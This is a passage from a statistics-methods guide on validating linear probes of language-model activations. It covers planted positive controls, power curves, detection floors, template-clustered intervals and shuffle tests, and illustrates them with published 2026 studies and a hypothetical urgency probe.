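|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenisation and chat template | tested | tested | bypassed |
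| Saving the right token and layer | tested | tested | bypassed |
| Matching activations to labels | tested if the labels share a file | tested if the labels share a file | usually bypassed |
| Scaling, folds, layer choice, training | tested | tested | tested |
| Statistical test | tested | tested | tested |
| Control over strength | none | approximate | exact |

The third row depends on how she stores the labels. If she adds the vector after joining activations and labels, each activation receives the vector that matches its label, even if the join paired them wrongly, so the control would miss the error. "Tested" means only that the control would reveal a fault severe enough to hide that particular signal. For example, a probe might still distinguish questions from statements even if a duplicated start token had distorted the activations.

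### A null result with two controls

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) used two controls to defend a null result about what models can report. The study altered the internal computation of eight open-weight models in some runs but not in others, and asked the models whether anything had changed. Their answers had an AUROC of 0.5007 over 11,216 pairs of runs. The alterations may have left nothing to report, or the scoring may have been unable to register a correct report.

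To test the first possibility, Ferrara trained linear probes on the same activations in two of the models. The probes detected altered runs with accuracies of 95.8% and 75.0%, and none of 200 refits on shuffled labels reached these values. To test the second, Ferrara put a model fine-tuned to report such alterations through the same pipeline. It correctly classified all 100 altered and 100 unaltered runs. The test used directions that had not appeared in its training.

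The fine-tuned model made no mistakes, so this control shows that the pipeline can detect perfect reporting, but not that it would detect weak reporting. For weak effects, Ferrara relies on an equivalence test, which puts any advantage over chance below 0.15 percentage points of AUROC. This null result applies only to the models' yes-or-no answers. One model always gave the same answer, but its confidence in that answer separated altered from unaltered runs with an AUROC of 0.647.

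### From graded injections to a power curve

A pipeline can have no false positives because it detects almost nothing. In *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information*, Liang, Yue and colleagues (2026) tested whether internal signals in image classifiers help predict the classifiers' errors beyond what their outputs reveal. They first generated labels that depended only on the classifier's confidence, so the internal signals could add nothing. A comparison of small neural-network probes still showed a benefit in 308 of 600 tests. The cause was a rule that stopped training based on accuracy, although the comparison used a different score. Changing the rule removed these false positives.

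But when Liang and colleagues planted a weak signal, the repaired comparison detected it in 0 of 20 runs in each of two settings. A permutation test that allowed for the dependence between the internal signals and the outputs detected it in 11 of 20 runs in one setting and 10 of 20 in the other, and gave at most one false positive in 20 runs without a signal. Twenty runs give only a rough estimate of power, but with zero detections, the repaired comparison is unlikely to detect this signal as often as 15% of the time.

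Power is the probability of detecting a signal of a given strength. For the emergency pipeline, the researcher can estimate it as follows:

1. Deal random labels to the 24 templates, with six emergency and six routine templates on each side.
2. Draw 12 templates with replacement from each side, keeping all copies of a template in one fold.
3. Add the vector to every sentence according to its template's planted label.
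4. Run the whole analysis, including the choice of layer, and record its accuracy and whether the test is significant.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 several hundred times at each of several strengths, including zero.

The power curve shows the share of runs that give a significant result at each strength. The detection floor is the smallest strength at which that share reaches a chosen level, such as 80%. A researcher can also report the average accuracy at that strength, which readers will find easier to interpret. With 400 runs, an estimated power of 80% has a standard error of two percentage points.

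Step 2 draws whole templates for the same reason as the cluster bootstrap. The floor will probably be slightly too high, because each draw repeats some templates and so gives the probe less variety to learn from.

The curve at strength zero gives the false-positive rate, which should be about 5%. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* measures this rate by running its full pipeline, including grouped folds, on noise. The theoretical spread for AUROC was too narrow for its results because cross-validation adds variation that the theory omits. If the rate at strength zero is far above 5%, the power at other strengths is inflated too, and the researcher needs to correct the test first.

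### The detection floor with 24 templates

She can get a rough floor without any simulation. For a two-sided test at 5% and 80% power, the normal approximation is

$$\text{floor}\approx 0.50+(1.96+0.84)\times\mathrm{SE}=0.50+2.80\times0.058=0.66.$$

The 1.96 is the cut-off for significance. Adding 0.84 puts the true accuracy far enough above the cut-off that only 20% of experiments fall below it by chance. With 24 families, the t-distribution is more accurate. It raises the multiplier from 2.80 to about 2.93 and the floor to 0.67.

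The table holds the intra-family correlation at 0.3 and compares two ways of doubling the data.

| Design | Sentences | Standard error | Detection floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 templates, 20 sentences each | 480 | 0.058 | 0.670 |
| 24 templates, 40 sentences each | 960 | 0.056 | 0.665 |
| 48 templates, 20 sentences each | 960 | 0.041 | 0.617 |

Adding more sentences per template hardly helps here either, since even an unlimited number would lower the floor only to 0.66. If the researcher treated her 480 sentences as independent, she would calculate a floor of 0.56 and wrongly believe that her experiment could reliably detect an accuracy of 0.60.

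If the probe's true accuracy is 0.60, an experiment of this size has about a 38% chance of a significant result. Her p-value of 0.10 is therefore unsurprising whether or not the effect is real. She would need about 65 templates to reach 80% power. That estimate assumes the probe's accuracy stays at 0.60, but it might rise because the extra templates would also provide more training data.

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, show why the formula is only a starting point. They estimated how many test questions an auditor must examine to discover that a model saw some of them in training. They used the same kind of formula, with a multiplier of 2.486 for a one-sided test, and counted near-duplicate questions as one. In all nine of their validated settings, the formula recommended small numbers of questions, and it was unreliable at those sizes.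 Simulating the actual test fixed this problem, though the resulting sample sizes were always cautious.

The detection floor depends on the unit of analysis, just as a confidence interval does. *A Controlled, Internally Audited Negative Result* (2026), a study of deepfake detectors, estimated its floor at 0.9 percentage points of AUROC when it pooled videos, and at 1.5 points when it used the training run as the unit, with three runs per condition. The paper notes that an effect below the floor could still have produced a significant result, but would have done so less than 80% of the time.

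### A power curve from artificial activations

In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) calculated a power curve for a probe meant to detect benchmark contamination. The probe compares a model's activations on suspect test questions and on similar questions that the model probably never saw. Braun generated artificial activations with two simulators. One made every layer independent, and the other accumulated signals and noise from layer to layer, as a transformer does. Each simulated experiment had 200 suspect and 400 comparison questions.

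At a planted strength of 1.5, the method detected the signal in 86% of runs with the first simulator and 78% with the second. By a strength of 3, it detected every signal. Each rate came from 40 to 60 runs, so both are compatible with 80%, which puts the detection floor near 1.5. Strength is measured in the simulators' own units, which Braun has no way to convert into the number of times a model saw a question.

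On real models, the method was less sensitive than the simulations suggested. It subtracts a baseline estimated from the comparison questions, and the spread of this estimate across random splits was 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the null distribution. This problem did not appear in the simulations because their baseline was built from a feature that closely tracked the difference between the simulated questions. The features available in real text track such differences less well. Allowing for the extra variation raised the study's only significant p-value from 0.0075 to 0.0745. If the two sources of variation are independent, the total spread is 1.6 to 1.9 times that of the null alone, and the floor should rise by a similar factor.

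Braun also tested models that other researchers had deliberately trained on known benchmark questions, and found no significant effect. A positive control requires a signal known to be present in the activations. Here the training data certainly contained the questions, but nobody knows whether a few exposures leave a trace that a linear probe can read. The result could therefore reflect either an insensitive method or a missing signal.

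### When the signal is below the threshold

Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, also measured the real signal on the same scale as the planted one. The study used a one-layer transformer learning modular addition (sums that wrap around after 96), not a language model. It tested whether 15 internal measurements could identify saved versions of the model from different training runs that would respond alike to a change in training conditions. The measurements improved the matching by 16.1%, but 30% of the placebos, which swapped part of the measurements between runs, improved it at least as much.

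To find out what the test could detect, Truong added a signal to each saved version's 15 measurements. The signal was the part of that version's true response that simple quantities such as loss didn't predict. The p-value against the placebos was 0.197 at a signal strength of 0.5 and 0.016 at a strength of 1. On a common scale, the detection threshold was 0.710, and the corresponding signal in the real measurements was 0.092.

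According to the abstract, insensitivity is an unlikely explanation for the null result. This holds only for signals of the planted kind at or above 0.710, a limit given in the results section. The real signal was almost eight times weaker than that threshold, so the test would probably have missed a real effect of that size.

The threshold is also approximate. Truong tested six strengths on the same 15 pairs of training runs, so 0.710 is where the result became significant in one dataset, not the signal size that would be detected in 80% of experiments. The improvement in matching also didn't rise steadily with injection strength, since the weakest injection reduced it from 16.1% to 14.2%. Resampling the pairs of runs at each strength would show how much the threshold varies.

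### Signals unlike the planted one

Han, Kim and Jeon also planted the final answer in their saved activations by adding the vector that represents the correct candidate. The probe's accuracy in Qwen3.5-4B rose from 22.1% without the added vector to 97.5% with it at full strength. Accuracy was 31.7% at a tenth of that strength and 24.9% at about a thirtieth, so the probe could detect a weak signal of this kind.

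This doesn't show that the final answer was absent. The planted vector was the same one the probe uses to represent the candidate, so it was well suited to the probe. The model might encode its final answer along another direction, or in a form that no linear probe can read. Sensitivity also varied between tasks. On a set of logic puzzles, the probe scored 87.9% with the full-strength signal but only 17.7% with a tenth of it, barely above chance (17.3%). On a third task, the planted control failed. Han, Kim and Jeon recorded that attempt as uninformative and redesigned the probe before looking at its score on the real answers.

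The direction of the planted vector matters for the emergency probe too. Activations vary much more along some directions than others, so a vector that is easy to detect along a low-variance direction can be undetectable at the same strength along a high-variance one. The researcher should express the strength relative to the natural variation along the chosen direction, and calculate the detection floor for several directions, including some with high variance.

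Planting the same vector at the same strength in every template also makes the task too easy. Her real probe was right 95% of the time on some templates and 20% on others, so the signal it uses is not equally reliable across templates. She can make the injection more realistic by varying its strength between templates and planting no vector in some.

The same applies to a phrase planted in the text. If every sentence contains a day of the week that reveals its label, the probe's accuracy may be close to 1.0, which is little evidence that the pipeline would detect a property that gives 0.67. Adding the phrase to a third of the sentences in each template would lower the accuracy to about 0.67, but it would spread the successes evenly across templates. That would make them easier to detect than in the real experiment, where they come in whole families. It is better to add the phrase to all 20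 sentences in eight of the 24 templates, four for each planted label. If the probe gets those sentences right and guesses on the rest, its accuracy is also about 0.67, and the successes are clustered by family.

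## How are the checks combined and reported in one experiment?

The researcher should run her positive control before she looks at the result for urgency. If she saw the result first, she would be tempted to keep adjusting the pipeline after an accuracy of 0.50, or to stop looking for faults after an accuracy of 0.60. For the same reason, she should write down beforehand what she will conclude from each possible outcome.

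### The protocol

```
# 1. Fix in advance: families, headline score, layer rule, cut-off, readings
X = saved activations for every sentence and layer
y = one label per template

function analyse(inputs, labels):
    # 2. Split by family
    folds = whole templates, two of each class per fold
    check that no template is in two folds
    for each fold:
        choose layer and penalty using the training templates only
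        fit the probe on the training templates
        score the held-out templates
    return the accuracy on each template

# 3. Positive control
control = analyse(X, known_labels)
if control is not clearly above chance: stop and find out why

# 4. Real analysis
acc = analyse(X, y)

# 5. Clustered interval for K templates
interval = mean(acc) ± t_cutoff(K - 1) * sd(acc) / sqrt(K)

# 6. Shuffle audit
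for b = 1 to B:
    null[b] = mean(analyse(X, shuffle y among templates))
p = (1 + number of null[b] >= mean(acc)) / (B + 1)

# 7. Surface baseline
base = analyse(word counts and length, y)
gap = clustered interval for acc - base, template by template
```

Steps 3, 4, 6 and 7 call the same function, so the shuffles repeat every choice made in the real analysis. Alve (2026), in *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation*, simulated health data from 40 people with no real effect and picked the best of eight prediction methods. The test gave a false positive in 4% of datasets when the shuffles repeated that choice, and in 24% when they refitted only the winning method. The rates differ because repeating the choice raised the 95th percentile of the null AUROC from 0.667 to 0.719, though each rate comes from only about 25 datasets. Miglani and colleagues shuffled labels but kept the scores of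 their fitted probes fixed, and they acknowledge that a proper calibration would need refitting.

The check in step 2 should also count pairs whose two inputs are identical. Kirin's study of human preference had 649 such pairs among its 8,000 test pairs. In 615 of them, the tokeniser had cut off the end of a long conversation, where the replies differed. The other 34 had identical texts to begin with. The probe gave both inputs in each pair the same score, and the scoring rule counted every tie as an error.

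The researcher can also estimate her detection floor before step 4, because planting signals under random labels does not reveal the result for urgency.

### What each outcome means

| Outcome | Reading | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Effect above chance, null centred on chance, small p | The activations carry information related to the label | Compare with the surface baseline |
| Effect above chance, null centred well above chance | Some step inflates the score, though a real signal may also be present | Find the step, correct it and rerun |
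| No effect, positive control detected | A signal like the planted one, at or above the detection floor, is unlikely | Report the floor with the result |
| No effect, positive control missed | No conclusion about the model | Repair or replace the method |
| Interval and shuffle test disagree | The result depends on the source of variation | Look at the family accuracies and the fitting steps |

A null above 0.50 does not always indicate a mistake, because it also occurs when the researcher openly reports the best of 80 layers and every shuffle repeats that search.

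Interpreting the third row requires both the detection floor and the positive control. Alve also tried to predict depression scores from the smartphone data of 38 students, seven of whom were above the cut-off. The AUROC was 0.636, with a p-value of 0.17. With so few positive cases, shuffled AUROCs would have a standard deviation of about 0.12, so the true AUROC would have to be roughly 0.80 for a one-sided test to detect a signal 80% of the time. The study therefore provides little evidence about weaker signals.

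A positive control can fail even when there is no bug. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Merin, 2026) tested whether language models work out intermediate values in arithmetic problems before writing them. For its positive control, a probe on the last token of the prompt tried to recover a digit from the question. Its accuracy was 40.8%, the same as always guessing the most common digit.

Merin then made ten copies of each question that differed only in that digit, and subtracted each family's average activation before training the probe. In Ouro-1.4B, a small model that applies its layers several times per token, this probe recovered the digit with 92% to 97% accuracy on unseen templates, compared with 15% to 23% for the ordinary probe and 10% for chance. The activations contained the digit, but differences between questions obscured it when the probe used one prompt at a time. An ordinary probe's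 failure to find a computed value at that position would therefore not have been evidence that the model had not computed it.

### When the interval and the shuffle test disagree

The clustered interval describes how accuracy would vary across new test templates, with the trained probes held fixed. The shuffle test measures how often the whole analysis, including fitting, would do as well on these templates if the labels were unrelated to the activations.

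Some disagreements come only from mismatched cut-offs, because a 95% interval corresponds to a one-sided shuffle p-value of 0.025, not 0.05.

An interval can exclude chance when the shuffle test is not significant, usually because the interval omits the variation from fitting the probe. Alve compared the two methods on simulated data with no effect, for groups of 20, 40 and 80 people. The interval from resampling people excluded chance in 10% to 17% of datasets, while the shuffle test rejected the null in 2.5% to 10%. Across all three sizes, that is about 20 false positives for the interval and 7 for the shuffle test in 140 datasets. Part of the excess at 20 people is probably because bootstrap intervals are too narrow for small samples. Braun found a smaller gap in the same direction, with up to 9% false positives for a bootstrap over test items and about 2% for shuffles that refitted the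 probe. The shuffle test is the better guide to whether any signal exists.

The opposite disagreement can occur when labels vary within families. Suppose each of 24 templates has ten true and ten false statements, and the probe's accuracy varies between templates as in the emergency experiment, from 0.95 on six templates to 0.20 on another six. The average is again 0.60, with a clustered interval of 0.48 to 0.72, which includes 0.50. But shuffling labels within each template brings the accuracy on every template close to 0.50. The null distribution therefore has a standard deviation of only about 0.023, and 0.60 is more than four standard deviations above its mean.

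Both results are correct. The labels are related to the activations in these templates, but the relation reverses in a quarter of them, so the average for a new set of templates could be at chance. A researcher who wants to use the probe on new templates should rely on the interval.

### The emergency experiment

Suppose the researcher's positive control, which separates questions from statements, scores 0.92, and a classifier that uses only word counts and length scores 0.57 on urgency. Her paper would combine these scores with the results already calculated and report the following.

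| Item | Value |
|---|---|
| Number and size of families | 24 templates, 12 per class, 20 sentences each |
| Intra-family correlation | ρ = 0.30, for a design effect of 6.7 |
| Split rule | Whole templates in six folds, none in two folds |
| Choice of layer and penalty | Inner grouped cross-validation on training templates |
| Headline effect | Accuracy 0.60, clustered 95% interval 0.48 to 0.72 |
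| Unit of shuffling | Labels of whole templates |
| Number of shuffles | B = 999 |
| Null distribution | Mean 0.50, standard deviation 0.059, one-sided p = 0.05 |
| Positive control | Questions against statements, 0.92 |
| Detection floor | Accuracy of 0.67, at 80% power |
| Surface baseline | Word counts and length, 0.57 |

These figures would justify three sentences:

> A linear probe distinguished emergencies from routine requests in held-out templates with 60% accuracy (24 templates; 95% interval clustered by template, 48% to 72%). Analyses with shuffled template labels averaged 50% accuracy, and 5% of them reached at least 60%. Because the interval includes 50%, the result doesn't establish that the probe can read the distinction. It doesn't rule out a weak distinction either, since the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a true accuracy of 67% and a lower chance of detecting anything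 weaker.

With 65 templates and the same accuracy, the interval would be about 0.53 to 0.67. She could then write that the activations carry information related to urgency, but not that the probe detects more than vocabulary, because its 0.03 lead over the word-count classifier would be well within the noise.

Reporting the mean and spread of the null lets readers see why a result failed. In *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026), a probe on brain recordings reached an AUROC of 0.670 in a binary dementia task. Shuffled labels gave a mean of 0.517 with a standard deviation of 0.106, and the p-value was 0.099. The null was so wide that the data could not have confirmed even a fairly good classifier. This control averaged each patient's recordings, but the study's main score was for short segments, so the p-value does not apply directly to that score.

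The Python library *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) covers part of the protocol by computing cluster-bootstrap intervals and permutation tests from a table of scores. Its paired permutation test flips the sign of each item's difference separately, so a researcher whose items are grouped into families should first average the scores within each family. Because the library works on finished scores, it cannot refit the probe or repeat the choice of layer.

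### Published practice

Kirin's study of logic questions follows much of this protocol. It splits the data by question, checks the split in code, and resamples questions to compute confidence intervals. Before generating the data, Kirin also fixed the rule for where to read the activations. The probe reads the longest opening stretch of reasoning in which at least 75% of training responses have not yet stated an answer. That stretch was 48 tokens long.

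The paper reports what its corrections changed. An earlier version described its probe as reading "strictly pre-answer" text. Kirin withdrew that description after an audit of 1,557 answers found that 56% stated the correct conclusion before the point where the probe stopped reading. In a second task, where a probe ranks candidate answers, 195 mathematics items had colliding identifiers, so the same identifier could appear on both sides of the split. The probe scored 0.669 on the old split and 0.627 without those items, though Kirin also changed how ties count.

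The shuffle audit is the weakest part of the study. Kirin trained one ranking probe on shuffled labels at each of four combinations of layer and pass. These probes picked a best answer 33% to 42% of the time, where chance is 28%, and Kirin has not found the reason. Sampling error in the 600 test groups is only about two percentage points, so it cannot explain 42%. The null distribution could be centred above chance. It could also be centred on chance but wide, because a probe trained on shuffled labels can happen to point in a useful direction. Several hundred shuffles would distinguish these cases.

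The study also has no planted signal to show what its inconclusive tests could have detected. On school mathematics problems, the probe ranked a correct answer above an incorrect answer to the same problem 53% of the time (interval 45% to 61%). Kirin labels this "unresolved", meaning the interval is too wide to show an effect or rule one out.

Merin also sets numerical limits for each verdict in advance. One test replaces the part of the activations that carries a value with the same part from another problem, and measures how often the model's answer changes to match. Merin calls the value "used" if this happens at least 10 percentage points more often than with a random replacement, and "not used" if the upper end of the interval is below 2 points. Anything in between is "unclear", and a test whose positive control fails is "unscorable". In Ouro-1.4B, the replacement changed 4% of answers,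 compared with 0.3% for a random one, so the verdict is "unclear". The limits are conventions, but they keep Merin from reporting a small nonzero effect as a discovery.

Fixed verdicts also suit a validity audit of a finished probe, when the auditor has the probe and its test sentences but not the full training history. She can compare the probe with a text classifier, or delete a suspicious phrase and check whether the score falls more than it does after deleting a random phrase of the same length. If a check is missing, the verdict should be "insufficient evidence" rather than "invalid". But she cannot tell from these materials how the experimenter chose the layer or whether any family appeared on both sides of the original split. A probe can pass every test on the supplied sentences despite problems with either, so the auditor also needs the family identifiers and the training code.

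### Objections

Clustering reduces 480 sentences to 24 numbers, but it still uses all the data, because each number is an average of 20 scores and so is more precise than a single score. With one sentence per template, the standard error would be 0.10 instead of 0.058. Clustering does lower apparent power, but much of that power is false. In Alve's simulation with 20 people, a test that counted every recording as independent reported an effect in 77.5% of datasets that had a real one and in 70% of datasets that had none. The shuffle test reported an effect in 25% and 10% of them, respectively. Twenty people were too few to detect that effect reliably, and the larger number of recordings concealed this.

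A second objection is cost, because a full audit refits the probe at every layer for every shuffle. The language model does not have to run again, though, and for the emergency experiment with 80 layers the saved activations take up only about 1.3 gigabytes. Braun removes most of the remaining cost by using ridge regression, a linear probe that fits the labels by least squares with a penalty on large weights. Its held-out scores $\hat u$ are a matrix multiplied by the labels,

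$$\hat u=\Pi\,y,$$

and $\Pi$ depends only on the activations, the folds and the penalty. The researcher computes it once per layer and then multiplies it by each set of shuffled labels. For 480 sentences, 80 layers and 1,000 shuffles, that is about 18 billion multiplications, which takes a laptop seconds. Logistic regression does not allow this shortcut.

The folds have to stay the same for every shuffle, and they also have to stay balanced. She can meet both requirements by shuffling labels only among the four templates in each fold. Every fold then keeps two templates per class, and the six folds still allow $6^6=46{,}656$ labellings. Choosing the layer inside each training set takes additional matrices, but these don't depend on the labels either.

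The objection about analytic freedom is harder to answer, because a researcher who picks her checks after seeing the result can keep the ones it passes. If a result has to pass every check, adding another can only make a false claim less likely. The danger comes from choosing among versions of a check or dropping one that failed. Alve notes that a shuffle test calibrates only the final analysis and cannot correct for choices made while developing it. Correcting for those choices requires a plan fixed in advance or new data.

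Merin's test for computed values failed its positive control. Merin then redesigned the test, set its threshold on 420 simulated datasets without the effect, and judged it only on controls it had not been tried on. One of the planned controls was unusable because the model solved 78% of the problems and the rule required 80%. Merin reports that it substituted another model after seeing this result.

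Fixing the analysis plan in advance can leave a paper with few confirmed findings. *Not One Belief* (2026), a study of confidence signals in conversation, registered two hypotheses about what happens when a user tries to mislead a model. The first was that a probe would predict correct answers better than the model's stated confidence. The probe's advantage was 0.06, with an interval that included zero. The second required stated confidence to rise, but it fell by 0.17. The paper reports both failures and labels all its other results exploratory, except those from two later preregistered studies.

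An analysis plan can leave a choice open even when it includes the code. Kirin had fixed the analysis before testing whether activations predict correct answers better than question difficulty and the model's confidence do. The improvement in AUROC was 0.053, with an interval from −0.006 to 0.109. But the code did not specify how to order questions when assigning them to folds, so the order depended on the computer. Kirin tried 31 random orders, and the interval excluded zero in 16 of them. Fixing one random seed in advance would have prevented anyone from choosing among these results, but whether the interval excluded zero would still have depended on the seed. Averaging over many fold assignments, in the real analysis and in every shuffle, removes most of that dependence.
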